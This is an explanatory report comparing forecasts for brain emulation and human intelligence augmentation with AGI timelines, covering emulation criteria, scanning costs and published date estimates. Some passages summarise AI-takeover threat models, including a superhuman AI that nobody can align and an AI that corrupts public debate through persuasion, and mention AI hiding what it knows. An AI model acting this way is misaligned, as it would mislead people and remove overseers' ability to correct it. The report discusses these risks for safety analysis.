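# Forecasting brain emulation and human intelligence augmentation, and whether safety insights will come in time

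## The technologies and the argument that safety work will come too late

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying a brain into a computer so closely that the copy behaves as the original would, and for the same internal reasons. Human intelligence augmentation means raising people's cognitive ability by genetic, medical or electronic means. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and no treatment makes people much more intelligent than today's smartest people. Both ideas come up in debates about artificial intelligence because some researchers expect advanced AI to escape human control and hope that emulated or enhanced people could work out how to prevent it. Others worry that emulation would add to the danger. When either technology arrives therefore matters mainly relative to when advanced AI does, and many who compare the timelines conclude that the help will come too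 late.

### Emulation, augmentation and general AI

A brain emulation has to reproduce the causal processes inside a brain, down to a level of biological detail that its builders choose, while a simulation only has to reproduce the brain's outputs. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

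*Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, describes a small working example of brain emulation in the fruit fly. Other scientists had spent five years producing the fly's connectome, a map of all its neurons (about 140,000) and the connections between them. In 2024 a group at Berkeley turned that map into a computer model, sent artificial sugar signals into its taste neurons and let the activity spread. The firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced an act of feeding and grooming. The model is still far from a virtual fly. The group silenced most of the brain so that it would not interfere, and the model cannot fly, socialise or learn. Learning depends on update rules, which govern how neurons and their connections change with experience over hours to years, and most emulation work so far leaves them out.

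For augmentation, the question is how large a gain would make a difference to AI safety. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2024) aims for many people with intelligence seven standard deviations above the average, which he calls strong augmentation. Chance would produce someone at that level about once in a trillion births. Weaker gains would be welcome too, but the hard part is finding any method that raises general intelligence. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* argues that researchers who had such a method could probably develop it into a strong one.

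Reprogenetics, the first of two routes, means selecting or editing the genomes of future children. It relies on polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many gene variants. Benson-Tilsen cites a score that explains a little over 12% of the variance in measured IQ, so its correlation with IQ is about 0.35 (the square root of 0.12), which he rounds down to one third. Selection that raised a genome's score by ten standard deviations would then raise expected IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Unless the parents start well above average, that gain would take their children less than halfway to his target of seven standard deviations. The estimate also assumes that the effects keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them. The children would have to grow up before they could do any research.

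Augmenting adults through implants, drugs, gene editing or cell transplants avoids that wait. One proposal would use electrodes to link distant areas of a single brain, adding to its natural long-range wiring. Today's implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, whereas Benson-Tilsen guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million, and current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. Editing the genes of adult brain cells is also limited, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active, the periods when a young brain learns most readily have passed, and some cells never receive the edit. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper estimate for that method is a gain of two or three standard deviations.

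General AI, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. Forecasters set the threshold differently, so a predicted date for general AI means little without the definition used. The Astral Codex Ten essay *My AI Opinions* sets it at AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Superintelligence is a later stage, when AI far exceeds the most capable people, and most fears about losing control of AI concern that stage or the approach to it.

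### A source of help and a source of danger

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, published on the forum LessWrong, reviews the main proposals for how emulation could help with AI safety. Developers could copy trusted people and run the copies at digital speed during a critical period. They could improve a faithful emulation step by step until it became a superintelligence that had started out human. Or they could study an emulation as a working example of human values, while building AI by other means.

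The case for augmentation rests on the difficulty of alignment, which means making an AI's goals fit what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that merely feels convincing, but that people a step or two smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann might catch such errors in their own work. Enhanced humans would also keep ordinary human motives, which nobody knows how to guarantee in a machine.

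In all these proposals, AI sets the deadline for the work of emulated or enhanced people. In their second role, the two technologies are themselves a source of danger. Benson-Tilsen, who favours augmentation, warns that even partial success at emulation could be a major advance towards general AI, because the size of software isn't limited by a skull. He also expects a higher risk of distorted values than with any other route, since the brain structures that matter most for values are among the hardest to model accurately. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues more bluntly that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good but solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of them would be quite bad, and that a research programme that makes progress is more likely to end up in the second range. Yudkowsky and Soares concede a milder worry about augmentation,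 that a small group of enhanced people might seize power.

Safety work on the new technology itself has its own deadline. For instance, somebody would need a reliable way to check that an emulation had kept the original person's values before anyone gave emulations serious responsibilities. The same forecast can therefore have opposite implications for the two roles. If human emulation is forty years off, it will probably not help with an AI crisis in fifteen years, but there are also forty years in which to make emulation safe, unless AI speeds up its development.

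### Deadline, lead time and safety window

In this debate, a deadline is the date after which people can no longer put a given safeguard in place, which need not be the date the technology arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that the date to plan around is the point of no return, when those trying to reduce the risk lose most of their power to do so, and that this may come years before any machine takes control. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined to its laboratory, but nobody knows how to align it, other developers will soon build their own, and too little time remains to persuade them of the danger. In another, weaker systems already earn so much money that political opposition blocks every attempt to slow down. In the third, an AI that is good at little except persuasion has damaged public debate so badly that governments can no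 longer take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds that influence may decline over several years, which makes a single date a useful simplification.

The deadline for safety work can also fall after a technology arrives. *My AI Opinions* uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between the arrival of an AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the day AI actually does half of them, and gives even odds that the gap will be shorter than ten years. A safeguard that developers can add while firms are still adopting the technology has a later deadline than one that must be part of the first system, so each safeguard needs its own deadline.

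A safety insight is an idea that shows what a safety problem is or how to solve it, before anyone has tested or adopted it. Suppose that a researcher thinks of a way to detect when an AI is hiding what it knows. Others must then build the tool, try it on real systems, find out where it fails, and persuade developers or regulators to use it. The time from the insight to a tested safeguard in use is the lead time. An insight is in time only if

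date of insight + lead time ≤ deadline.

The last useful date for an insight is therefore the deadline minus the lead time, and the safety window is the time from now until then. For example, if the deadline is 2038 and the lead time is four years, the last useful date is 2034, which leaves a window of eight years from 2026. These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. The other rows of the table show the effect of an earlier deadline, a longer lead time, or both.

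| Illustrative case | Deadline | Lead time | Last useful insight | Window from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2038 | 4 years | 2034 | 8 years |
| Deadline five years nearer | 2033 | 4 years | 2029 | 3 years |
| Lead time doubled | 2038 | 8 years | 2030 | 4 years |
| Both changes | 2033 | 8 years | 2025 | already closed |

Moving the deadline a year earlier has the same effect as adding a year to the lead time. In the last row, an insight would come too late even if somebody had it today, although the deadline is still seven years away.

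Getting help from emulated or enhanced people adds a step, because they must exist and then work on the problem before they have any insight to offer. Suppose that, in the starting case, the first useful emulations begin work in 2033 and need three years to solve an alignment problem. Their insight comes in 2036 and their safeguard in 2040, two years after the 2038 deadline. To meet the deadline, they would have had to begin by 2031.

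### The argument in five premises

The argument that such help will come too late appears in many places and seldom in full. Its parts are these:

1. Human brain emulation and strong augmentation are decades away.
2. General AI will probably come sooner.
3. A safety insight needs lead time before it protects anyone.
4. Nobody can compress that lead time enough.
5. Nobody will push the deadline back far enough.

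If the deadline falls at or before the arrival of general AI, the first two premises are enough to rule out help from emulated or enhanced people, however fast they work. Premises 3 and 4 matter if the deadline falls some years later, when help might still arrive in time. They also matter for ordinary researchers working now, whose insights have a lead time too. Premise 5 rules out the remaining option, delaying general AI.

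All five premises are uncertain. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about a third. The chance that help comes too late would be higher, because it can come too late even if one of the premises is false. But someone can find every premise likely and still think it worth preparing for the cases in which one is false.

The LessWrong memo accepts the conclusion for emulation. It puts human emulation decades away without general AI, expects general AI first, and considers a worldwide moratorium on AI unlikely. It also applies a version of premise 4 to building the emulation itself. Even with general AI to help, this would probably take about a year or more, because laboratory neurons need one to three months to mature and tests on mice have to precede a human scan. This work is serial, meaning that its steps must follow one another,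 so adding workers does not shorten it. How much of safety research is also serial is a separate question. The philosopher Toby Ord raised it for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, when he listed "serial depth" among the reasons why the value of safety work depends on when people do it.

Others who have worked in the two fields share this view. Schons took up brain emulation mainly hoping to limit the risks of AI, but now doubts that it will, because AI is developing so quickly. A commenter under Benson-Tilsen's overview researched augmentation for a few years, then left for AI alignment, convinced that there is too little time for even one generation of enhanced children. In the discussion of *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a March 2026 post, another commenter estimated that a child born today will not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years, while general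 AI may arrive within 15.

Benson-Tilsen doubts premise 2. He grants that reprogenetics is slow, but thinks "we probably have time", meaning some decades. Ord lends this view some support in *Broad Timelines*, where he finds too little evidence for anyone to be sure when AI will transform the world. This uncertainty weakens a confident version of premise 2, but does not show that general AI will arrive late.

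Yudkowsky and Soares resist premise 5, though they grant most of the earlier premises. They write that making humans smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on the alignment problem, far longer than a race between AI companies would allow. They propose shutting down frontier AI development first and using the time for augmentation, among other things. However, premise 5 is a prediction about what governments and companies will do, and an argument that they ought to stop does not refute it. Its truth depends on whether they can agree on a halt and maintain it for long enough. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also includes a warning that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. In a later interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo presented *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for how governments could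 delay superintelligence.

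## What counts as a brain emulation and what a human one still needs

The argument's first premise is that human brain emulation is decades away. Whether that is right depends on what counts as an emulation and how much work remains. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew up a roadmap for the field in 2008, when emulation was still largely theoretical. Zanichelli and colleagues take their distinction between simulation and emulation from that roadmap. They measure progress since then against three requirements: recording what a living brain does, mapping how its neurons connect, and building a model that fits both sets of data.

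### Minimal criteria and three different targets

Sorting real models into simulations and emulations takes criteria. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the same report, set five for what they call a minimal brain emulation:

- It includes nearly all of the brain's neurons.
- Its wiring follows an accurate connectome, down to individual synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another.
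- It distinguishes different types of cell.
- Its neurons are at least point neurons, which add up their inputs as if at a single spot and ignore the cell's branching shape.
- It works on the timescale of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that most neurons send.

The web edition defines "nearly all" as 95% of the neurons, while the full report defines it as 90%. A model can meet all five criteria and still be a poor likeness, because faithfulness, or how closely the model's predictions match the living brain, is measured separately. The criteria don't require learning either, so a model whose connections never change can qualify.

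Forecasts often treat three targets as one. The easiest is a model with fixed connections, which at human scale might hold a short conversation but would keep no lasting memory of it. A generic brain that learns is harder, since its builders would also need the rules by which connections change. Schons thinks any viable emulation must include learning, certain non-neuronal cells, and modulatory systems such as hormones, and he knows of no existing model that has them all. A copy of one person is harder still, because its memories and character have to come from a scan of that person's brain. For a generic brain, researchers can pool data from many individuals, as Schons expects them to do for the first emulations.

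Most proposals for using emulations in AI safety need the harder targets. An emulation of a trusted researcher would have to reproduce that particular person and be able to learn, since it would work on a problem for months. The date of the first human-scale model with fixed connections is therefore a poor guide to when emulations could help with safety.

### Three models against the criteria

The Berkeley group's fruit-fly model comes closest to meeting the criteria. It contains about 127,400 neurons, and estimates for the whole fly brain range from about 130,000 to 140,000. The model therefore covers between 91% and 98% of the brain's neurons, which meets the 90% threshold but perhaps not the 95% one. The group took the wiring from the connectome and used predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to determine whether it excites or inhibits the cells it contacts. The only number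 left to fit was a strength shared by all synapses. The group set it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, to about 80% of its maximum rate.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that, with that single setting, the model was right on 91% of 164 experimental predictions. A model with only one adjustable number is hard to tune to match the results, so this is good evidence that wiring explains much of what these circuits do. However, the tests mostly covered feeding and antennal grooming, and Philip Shiu, first author of the fly study, also co-wrote Zanichelli and colleagues' report.

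The model also simplifies a great deal. Its neurons fire only when something stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. It leaves out gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons) and treats dopamine as purely excitatory. It divides cells only into excitatory and inhibitory ones, which barely satisfies the criterion on cell types. On a generous reading, it is a minimal emulation with fixed connections.

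Critics of brain emulation often point out that nobody has emulated the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, even though it has only 300 neurons and its wiring has been public since 1986. The main obstacle is a lack of data on what the neurons do. The worm twists as it crawls, which makes its cells hard to follow under a microscope, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of them. Computing power is not the obstacle, since Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons.

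BAAIWorm, a 2024 worm model, shows how far the field has got. It places 136 finely detailed neurons in a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the body zigzags through its surroundings much as a real worm does. But the model includes less than half of the worm's neurons. Its builders also lacked measurements of the synapses, so they tuned them until the network's activity looked right.

Another team instead trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 time steps of 0.7 seconds each, and reaching 180 steps would take roughly thirty times as much data. However accurate the predictions become, the networks remain a simulation rather than an emulation, because nothing in them corresponds to the worm's wiring.

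The largest model, which researchers at Fudan University in China ran in 2024, is the least like an emulation. It had 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain, and ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of real speed, taking some ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain time. The team had no human connectome, so they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and MRI cannot show single cells, let alone synapses. They also cut the number of synapses to about 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real figure. The model meets the criterion on neuron count but not the one on wiring. It was a useful test of whether supercomputers can handle networks of that size, but it was not progress toward copying anyone's brain.

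### Recording a living brain

Only two kinds of technique, electrodes and optical imaging, can follow many single neurons at once. Electrodes time each spike to the millisecond but reach a few thousand cells at most. For optical imaging, researchers genetically alter neurons to glow when active, then film them through a microscope. The usual version tracks calcium inside the cell and covers far more neurons than electrodes do, but it typically takes 1 to 30 pictures a second, which is too slow to separate the individual spikes of many neurons. The table shows how far both recording and mapping had come when Zanichelli and colleagues completed their survey in September 2025.

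| Animal | Neurons | Single neurons recorded together | Wiring mapped to the synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About 150, at 1.7 pictures a second | Complete, in about ten individuals |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 70,000–80,000, at about 1 a second | Whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Those in the top third of the brain, at 8–12 a second | Complete, male and female |
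| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million, at 2 a second | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | About 100, by electrode during surgery | 1 cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain |

Nobody had recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. Voltage imaging, which is faster than calcium imaging, had recorded 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at 200 images a second, but only in a single fish.

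In mammals, the obstacle to recording every neuron is physical. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can resolve single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Sampling every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would mean 14 billion measurements a second, about 7,000 times the rate of the million-neuron recording. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record a whole mouse brain cell by cell. Researchers building a human emulation would therefore have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and chemistry.

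Results from the worm show why it is risky to rely on the wiring diagram alone. In one experiment, researchers used light to stimulate single neurons in the worm's head and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

More encouragingly, a model of the fly's visual system with about 45,000 neurons combined partial wiring data with training on a single task, detecting motion in film clips. Its artificial neurons developed response patterns that biologists already knew from real flies, and this result depended strongly on accurate wiring. Wiring may therefore be enough for some circuits but not others, and nobody can yet tell in advance which.

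### Mapping the wiring

To map a brain, technicians preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces every neuron through the stack. It mistakenly splits some neurons into pieces and fuses others together, and human proofreaders have to find and repair both kinds of error.

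Proofreading has long been the most expensive step. According to Schons, proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, and a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. In the human sample, reviewers needed over 3.5 hours per neuron and had finished only 104 of about 16,000 cells when the data came out. At that rate, proofreading the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours.

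The cost of mapping a neuron has nevertheless fallen from about $16,500 in today's money for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent projects on small animals. Mapping a whole brain for a billion dollars would require about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. The proofreading estimate works out to $100–300 per neuron. Schons puts the figure for rodents closer to $1,000, so the proofreading cost per neuron remains uncertain.

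Automation could remove most of that cost. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research, cuts human proofreading about eightyfold by checking whether each proposed join would produce a plausible neuron. If this held for a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's estimate of $7–21 billion would fall to roughly $90–260 million. Zanichelli and colleagues are more cautious, judging that the latest methods make volumes of a cubic millimetre, a small fraction of a mouse brain, affordable.

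The non-profit E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart by giving each one a distinctive combination of 18 proteins, which acts as a barcode. In a block of mouse tissue of about 0.01 cubic millimetres, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

The barcodes rely on expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details less than about 200 nanometres apart. After a sixteenfold expansion, it can separate details about 20 nanometres apart in the original tissue, which is enough to trace neurons and find synapses. Light microscopes also show colour, so dyes can mark the receptors and other proteins that affect a synapse's strength. Electron microscopes produce only grey images and miss most of this chemistry.

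### What a human scan would cost

Estimates of the work needed to scan a human brain usually scale up from the mouse. Nobody has yet imaged a whole mouse brain in enough detail to trace its wiring, so the mouse figures come from plans. Wellcome's plan used 20 electron microscopes for about five years, or 100 microscope-years (a microscope-year is one microscope running continuously for a year). Some sources cite a four-year version, or 80 microscope-years, sometimes as if the scan had been completed.

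A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres and a mouse brain at most half a cubic centimetre, a ratio of about 2,400. The table multiplies each mouse estimate by that ratio.

| Method | Mouse, microscope-years | Human, microscope-years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 electron microscopes for 4 years | 80 | 192,000 |
| 20 electron microscopes for 5 years | 100 | 240,000 |
| 40–50 electron microscopes for 5 years | 200–250 | 480,000–600,000 |
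| Expansion microscopy at its demonstrated speed | about 370 | about 890,000 |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | about 7 | about 16,000 |

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the figure of 40 to 50 microscopes by scaling up from an American project that plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres in five years with two machines. Simple proportion would give about 90, so even their figure may be low.

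The expansion rows start from a demonstration called LICONN, which imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that pace, one microscope would image about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year. Another system, ExA-SPIM, captures image data about 56 times faster, though at a resolution far too coarse to trace every neuron. The last row assumes engineers can combine LICONN's detail with ExA-SPIM's speed, which nobody has done.

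The low cost estimates come from this assumption. ExA-SPIM microscopes cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so the 16,000 needed to scan a human brain in a year would cost between $2.8 billion and $4 billion. This excludes staff, chemicals, computing and storage for the 2 zettabytes or more of raw images (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). If the model needed more proteins than one round of staining can show, each further round would mean imaging the whole brain again.

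Schons estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. He assumes that software does almost all the proofreading, puts a first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and multiplies by a thousand. A thousand is close to the ratio of human to mouse neuron counts, but imaging costs depend on brain volume, for which the ratio is more than twice as large. Scaling Wellcome's imaging budget by volume gives $480–720 billion. Schons's $100 billion covers a whole mapping project at today's equipment prices, whereas the $4 billion estimate covers only microscopes, which don't yet exist in the required form. Schons hopes that a complete human emulation will eventually cost tens of billions, which presumably depends on prices falling, and he allows for a tenfold error.

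### Fitting the model

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how each one responds. Modellers describe a neuron with equations whose adjustable values set, for example, how quickly it recovers after a spike. Even a simple digital neuron has between 100 and 10,000 such values. Modellers adjust them until the model's output matches recordings from real neurons, then test the model on recordings they held back. Finally, they can connect the model to a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

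A model can match a brain's activity for the wrong reasons, because different settings can produce the same activity. The Blue Brain Project faced this problem with a detailed model of 4.2 million neurons in a rat's cortex. Its builders had no connectome, so they let neurons connect where their branches came close together, then removed connections until the density was realistic. Much of the model's activity resembled that of living animals, but critics objected that its wiring was only statistically realistic. To narrow down the possible settings, modellers need to know what happens when experimenters switch particular neurons on or off.

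The most useful data would combine activity and wiring from the same animal. A collaboration between Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia research campus recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva during nine behavioural tasks, then scanned its brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to complete the connectome in 2026. The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse, then mapped the wiring of the same cubic millimetre of cortex.

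Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning from small animals how structure predicts function, then applying the result to mammals, whose brains cannot be fully recorded. Schons calls this kind of inference speculative and surprisingly underexplored. It might fail if mammalian neurons follow different rules, or if the scans miss something important. Researchers still do not know which biological details an emulation needs and have no agreed test for when one is good enough.

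### Update rules

An emulation that learned the way its original did would also need the update rules that most models leave out. Some synapses strengthen or weaken within seconds, others over hours, and neurons grow new connections and lose old ones over days and weeks.

Those rules may be the hardest part, because nobody can measure them directly on a large scale. To learn how a synapse changes, a researcher needs to know its state before and after some experience. The methods that show every synapse destroy the tissue, so they provide only one snapshot per brain. Recordings from living animals can last longer but usually follow few cells. One team collected about 15 hours of imaging in flies over a week, but only from small numbers of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial dataset on changing connections in zebrafish, even though the larval zebrafish brain is the easiest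 vertebrate brain to film.

Neurons grown in a dish offer a way round this, because a laboratory can stimulate many similar cells, preserve them at different times and compare their molecules. But cultured neurons differ from neurons in a brain, and nobody knows how many combinations of cell type, stimulus and time would have to be tested. If each measurement cost $100, a million would cost $100 million, a small addition to the price of a scan. A hundred million would cost $10 billion, more than all the microscopes in the cheapest plan.

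Drugs and injuries provide indirect evidence of how accurate the rules must be. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines can stop people from forming new memories while leaving them able to talk. Many patients who have lost a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak. These cases suggest that moment-to-moment thinking tolerates errors better than learning does. If so, an emulation with slightly wrong update rules might seem normal on its first day but become steadily less like the original over the following months. A short test would not reveal the fault, yet the safety proposals depend on emulations staying reliable through long projects.

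One reason to be less pessimistic is that people probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules that change it, so scientists might need to work out most of the rules only once. Simple rules may also be good enough, as simple model neurons were for the fly's feeding circuit. However, checking the fly model against biological experiments took only minutes of simulated behaviour, while a test of human learning would have to run for months.

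To copy a particular person, a team would have to know what the update rules depend on before scanning that person's brain. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the team later discovered that it had failed to record an important protein, it could not go back for it.

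## Published dates for human brain emulation

Few people have put a date on the first human brain emulation, and their central estimates range from the late 2040s to 2125. The late 2040s estimate is from Schons (2026). Sandberg simulated 100,000 possible futures in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) and arrived at 2064. The 2125 estimate comes from a survey of neuroscientists, *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025). The Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, gave a vaguer estimate in May 2026.

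| Source | Target | Central date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, 2026 | A generic human brain that learns | Late 2040s | 20 to 50 years later |
| Allen Institute, 2026 | A model that behaves like a human brain for the same reasons | "A few decades away" | None given |
| Sandberg, 2014, main version | A real-time model built from a scan of one human brain | 2064 | 2053–2080 (middle half of results) |
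| Sandberg, older computing data | Same | 2059 | 2047–2074 (middle half) |
| Sandberg, steady exponential growth in computing | Same | 2115 | 2101–2129 (middle half) |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025 | A copy that behaves indistinguishably from the original brain | 2125 | 2075 (10% chance) to 2200 (90%) |

The ranges in the last column measure different things, so a narrow range does not mean a more reliable forecast. Sandberg's dates are conditional on emulation arriving at some point.

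### Sandberg's simulation

In Sandberg's model, a human emulation needs enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. Nobody can predict any of these with confidence, so he used the Monte Carlo method, drawing each uncertain quantity at random, calculating the resulting date, and repeating this many times.

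Each run first draws the level of detail that the emulation requires. The draws centre on detailed electrophysiology, meaning a close model of each neuron's electrical behaviour, which was the consensus at the workshop behind the 2008 roadmap. They vary by about one level in either direction. The level of detail determines how many parts the model has, whether neurons, synapses or molecules, and how much computing each part takes:

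computing needed = number of parts × computing per part

The run then draws a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold step equally likely. It also draws a curve for how much computing a dollar will buy in future years. To make these curves, Sandberg repeatedly resampled historical data on computing and fitted an S-shaped line, which rises quickly and then levels off as physical limits set in. The hardware is ready in the first year when

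computing per dollar × budget ≥ computing needed.

Sandberg had no such trend to extend for scanning and neuroscience, so he guessed. He assumed that serious research would begin at some point in the thirty years after 2014. Scanning would then take about ten years, roughly as long as the mapping of the human genome, with a standard deviation of ten years. Interpreting the scan is the hardest step to estimate, and he gave its duration a standard deviation of thirty years. In his model, the emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

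Suppose a run has affordable hardware in 2050 and research starting in 2030. If scanning takes 12 years and interpretation takes 35, scanning is ready in 2042 and interpretation in 2065. The emulation therefore arrives in 2065, and faster computers would not make it arrive sooner.

Among the runs that produced an emulation, half did so before 2064 and only 2.4% before 2040. But in 20% of all runs, computing levelled off before it was powerful enough for emulation, so none ever arrived. Counting those runs, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is about 40%, and it passes 50% between 2064 and 2080. Sandberg warns against reading the 20% as a serious estimate of the chance of failure. The model assumes that the neuroscience problem can be solved.

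Sandberg advises taking the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the model mainly combines his own guesses. Some writers quote 2059 rather than 2064. The earlier date comes from previous versions of the model, which used computing data from 2001. In those versions, 51% of runs never produced an emulation, so the chance of success is about a quarter by 2059 and never reaches 50%.

How computing grows in the long run matters even more. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that in Sandberg's curves the cost of computing approaches a permanent floor by about 2040. The latest version of the paper includes a test with steady exponential growth and no floor. With the assumptions about brains unchanged, the median moved 51 years later, to 2115. A single exponential follows the long-run trend, which is slower than the growth since 2000 that the S-shaped curves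 pick up. Without a floor, computing eventually reaches any level required, but it takes longer to get there.

This sensitivity matters less if computing is no longer the main obstacle. Hardware was the last requirement to be ready in 56% of the main runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Schons sees biological data as the central problem instead. He estimates that about 20,000 of today's graphics processors could run a human-scale model with the simplest possible neurons, though slowly, because most of the processing time would go to moving data. More detailed neurons would need far more processors. If simple neurons are enough, the date depends mostly on scanning and neuroscience, for which Sandberg had only guesses.

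Events since 2014 also suggest that those guesses were somewhat early. Sandberg defined the start of serious research as a shift from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains, which hasn't yet happened for human brains. The largest American programme, run by the National Institutes of Health, aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. If every start date between 2014 and 2044 was equally likely, the average was 2029. Ruling out the years to 2026 moves the average to 2035 and adds six years to the average dates for scanning and neuroscience. The model also sets no limit on the scanning budget, although a human scan could cost far more than the $1 billion the model allows for computing.

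The model is more useful for showing how much warning people might get. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, researchers will already have working emulations of small animals, and anyone tracking computer prices can anticipate human emulation. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent stagnation, after most observers have stopped paying attention.

The last obstacle to be overcome also affects how many emulations can run at first. When hardware is the bottleneck, the first emulation takes a project's whole computing budget, between $1 million and $1 billion. When neuroscience is the bottleneck, computing may have become so cheap that $1 million buys thousands of emulations or more. A plan to run many copies of trusted researchers would need the second situation, or a further wait for prices to fall. Electricity could also limit such a plan. In most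 of the model's runs, an emulation uses much more power than a living brain, and in some it uses more than the whole world now generates. The model's dates don't account for this constraint.

### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues put the question to people who study brains but mostly don't work on emulation. Between August and October 2024 they wrote to specialists in engrams (the physical traces that memories leave in the brain) and to contributors to a computational neuroscience conference. Thirty-three of the 273 specialists whose addresses worked responded (12.1%), as did 279 of the 3,830 conference contributors (7.3%). Of these 312 respondents, 230 completed the survey.

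With response rates this low, the people who answered may differ from those who did not. However, the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory and offered $75 or $20, so it had no special appeal for emulation enthusiasts.

Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. These are the median answers:

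| Species | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median date of 2125 is approximate because respondents had to round to the nearest year on a list that went up in tens from 2025 to 2095, then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". If people rounded as instructed, the median guess lies between about 2110 and 2137. Even 2110 is more than forty years after Sandberg's main estimate, so rounding explains little of the gap between the two estimates.

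The survey also used a demanding definition of an emulation: a digital version of a brain whose behaviour would be indistinguishable from the original's. Meeting it would require copying an individual, including its memories. Respondents were unsure whether this is possible even in principle. Their median estimate was a 40% chance that a perfectly preserved brain, combined with recordings from other members of its species, would contain enough information for an emulation with the original's long-term memories. With recordings from the same individual, the median rose to 62%.

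These answers are hard to reconcile with even odds of a human emulation by 2125. Nobody foresees a way to record most of the neurons in a living human brain, so the first route, with its 40% chance, is the more realistic one. Perhaps respondents expect recording to improve, or had a looser standard in mind when they gave dates. Some commented that the meaning of "emulation" was unclear. Only about one in ten gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening.

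### Estimates from people close to the field

Schons based his dates on conversations with dozens of experts and on extrapolated technology trends. He expects a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. He thinks that if this succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s.

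Schons calls these timelines optimistic and adds margins of up to ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human. The margins only move the dates later, so the late 2040s are close to the earliest he considers realistic for the human, and his range extends to the late 2090s. Adding the minimum 20 years gives the late 2060s, a few years after Sandberg's 2064, so the two disagree less than the late 2040s date alone suggests.

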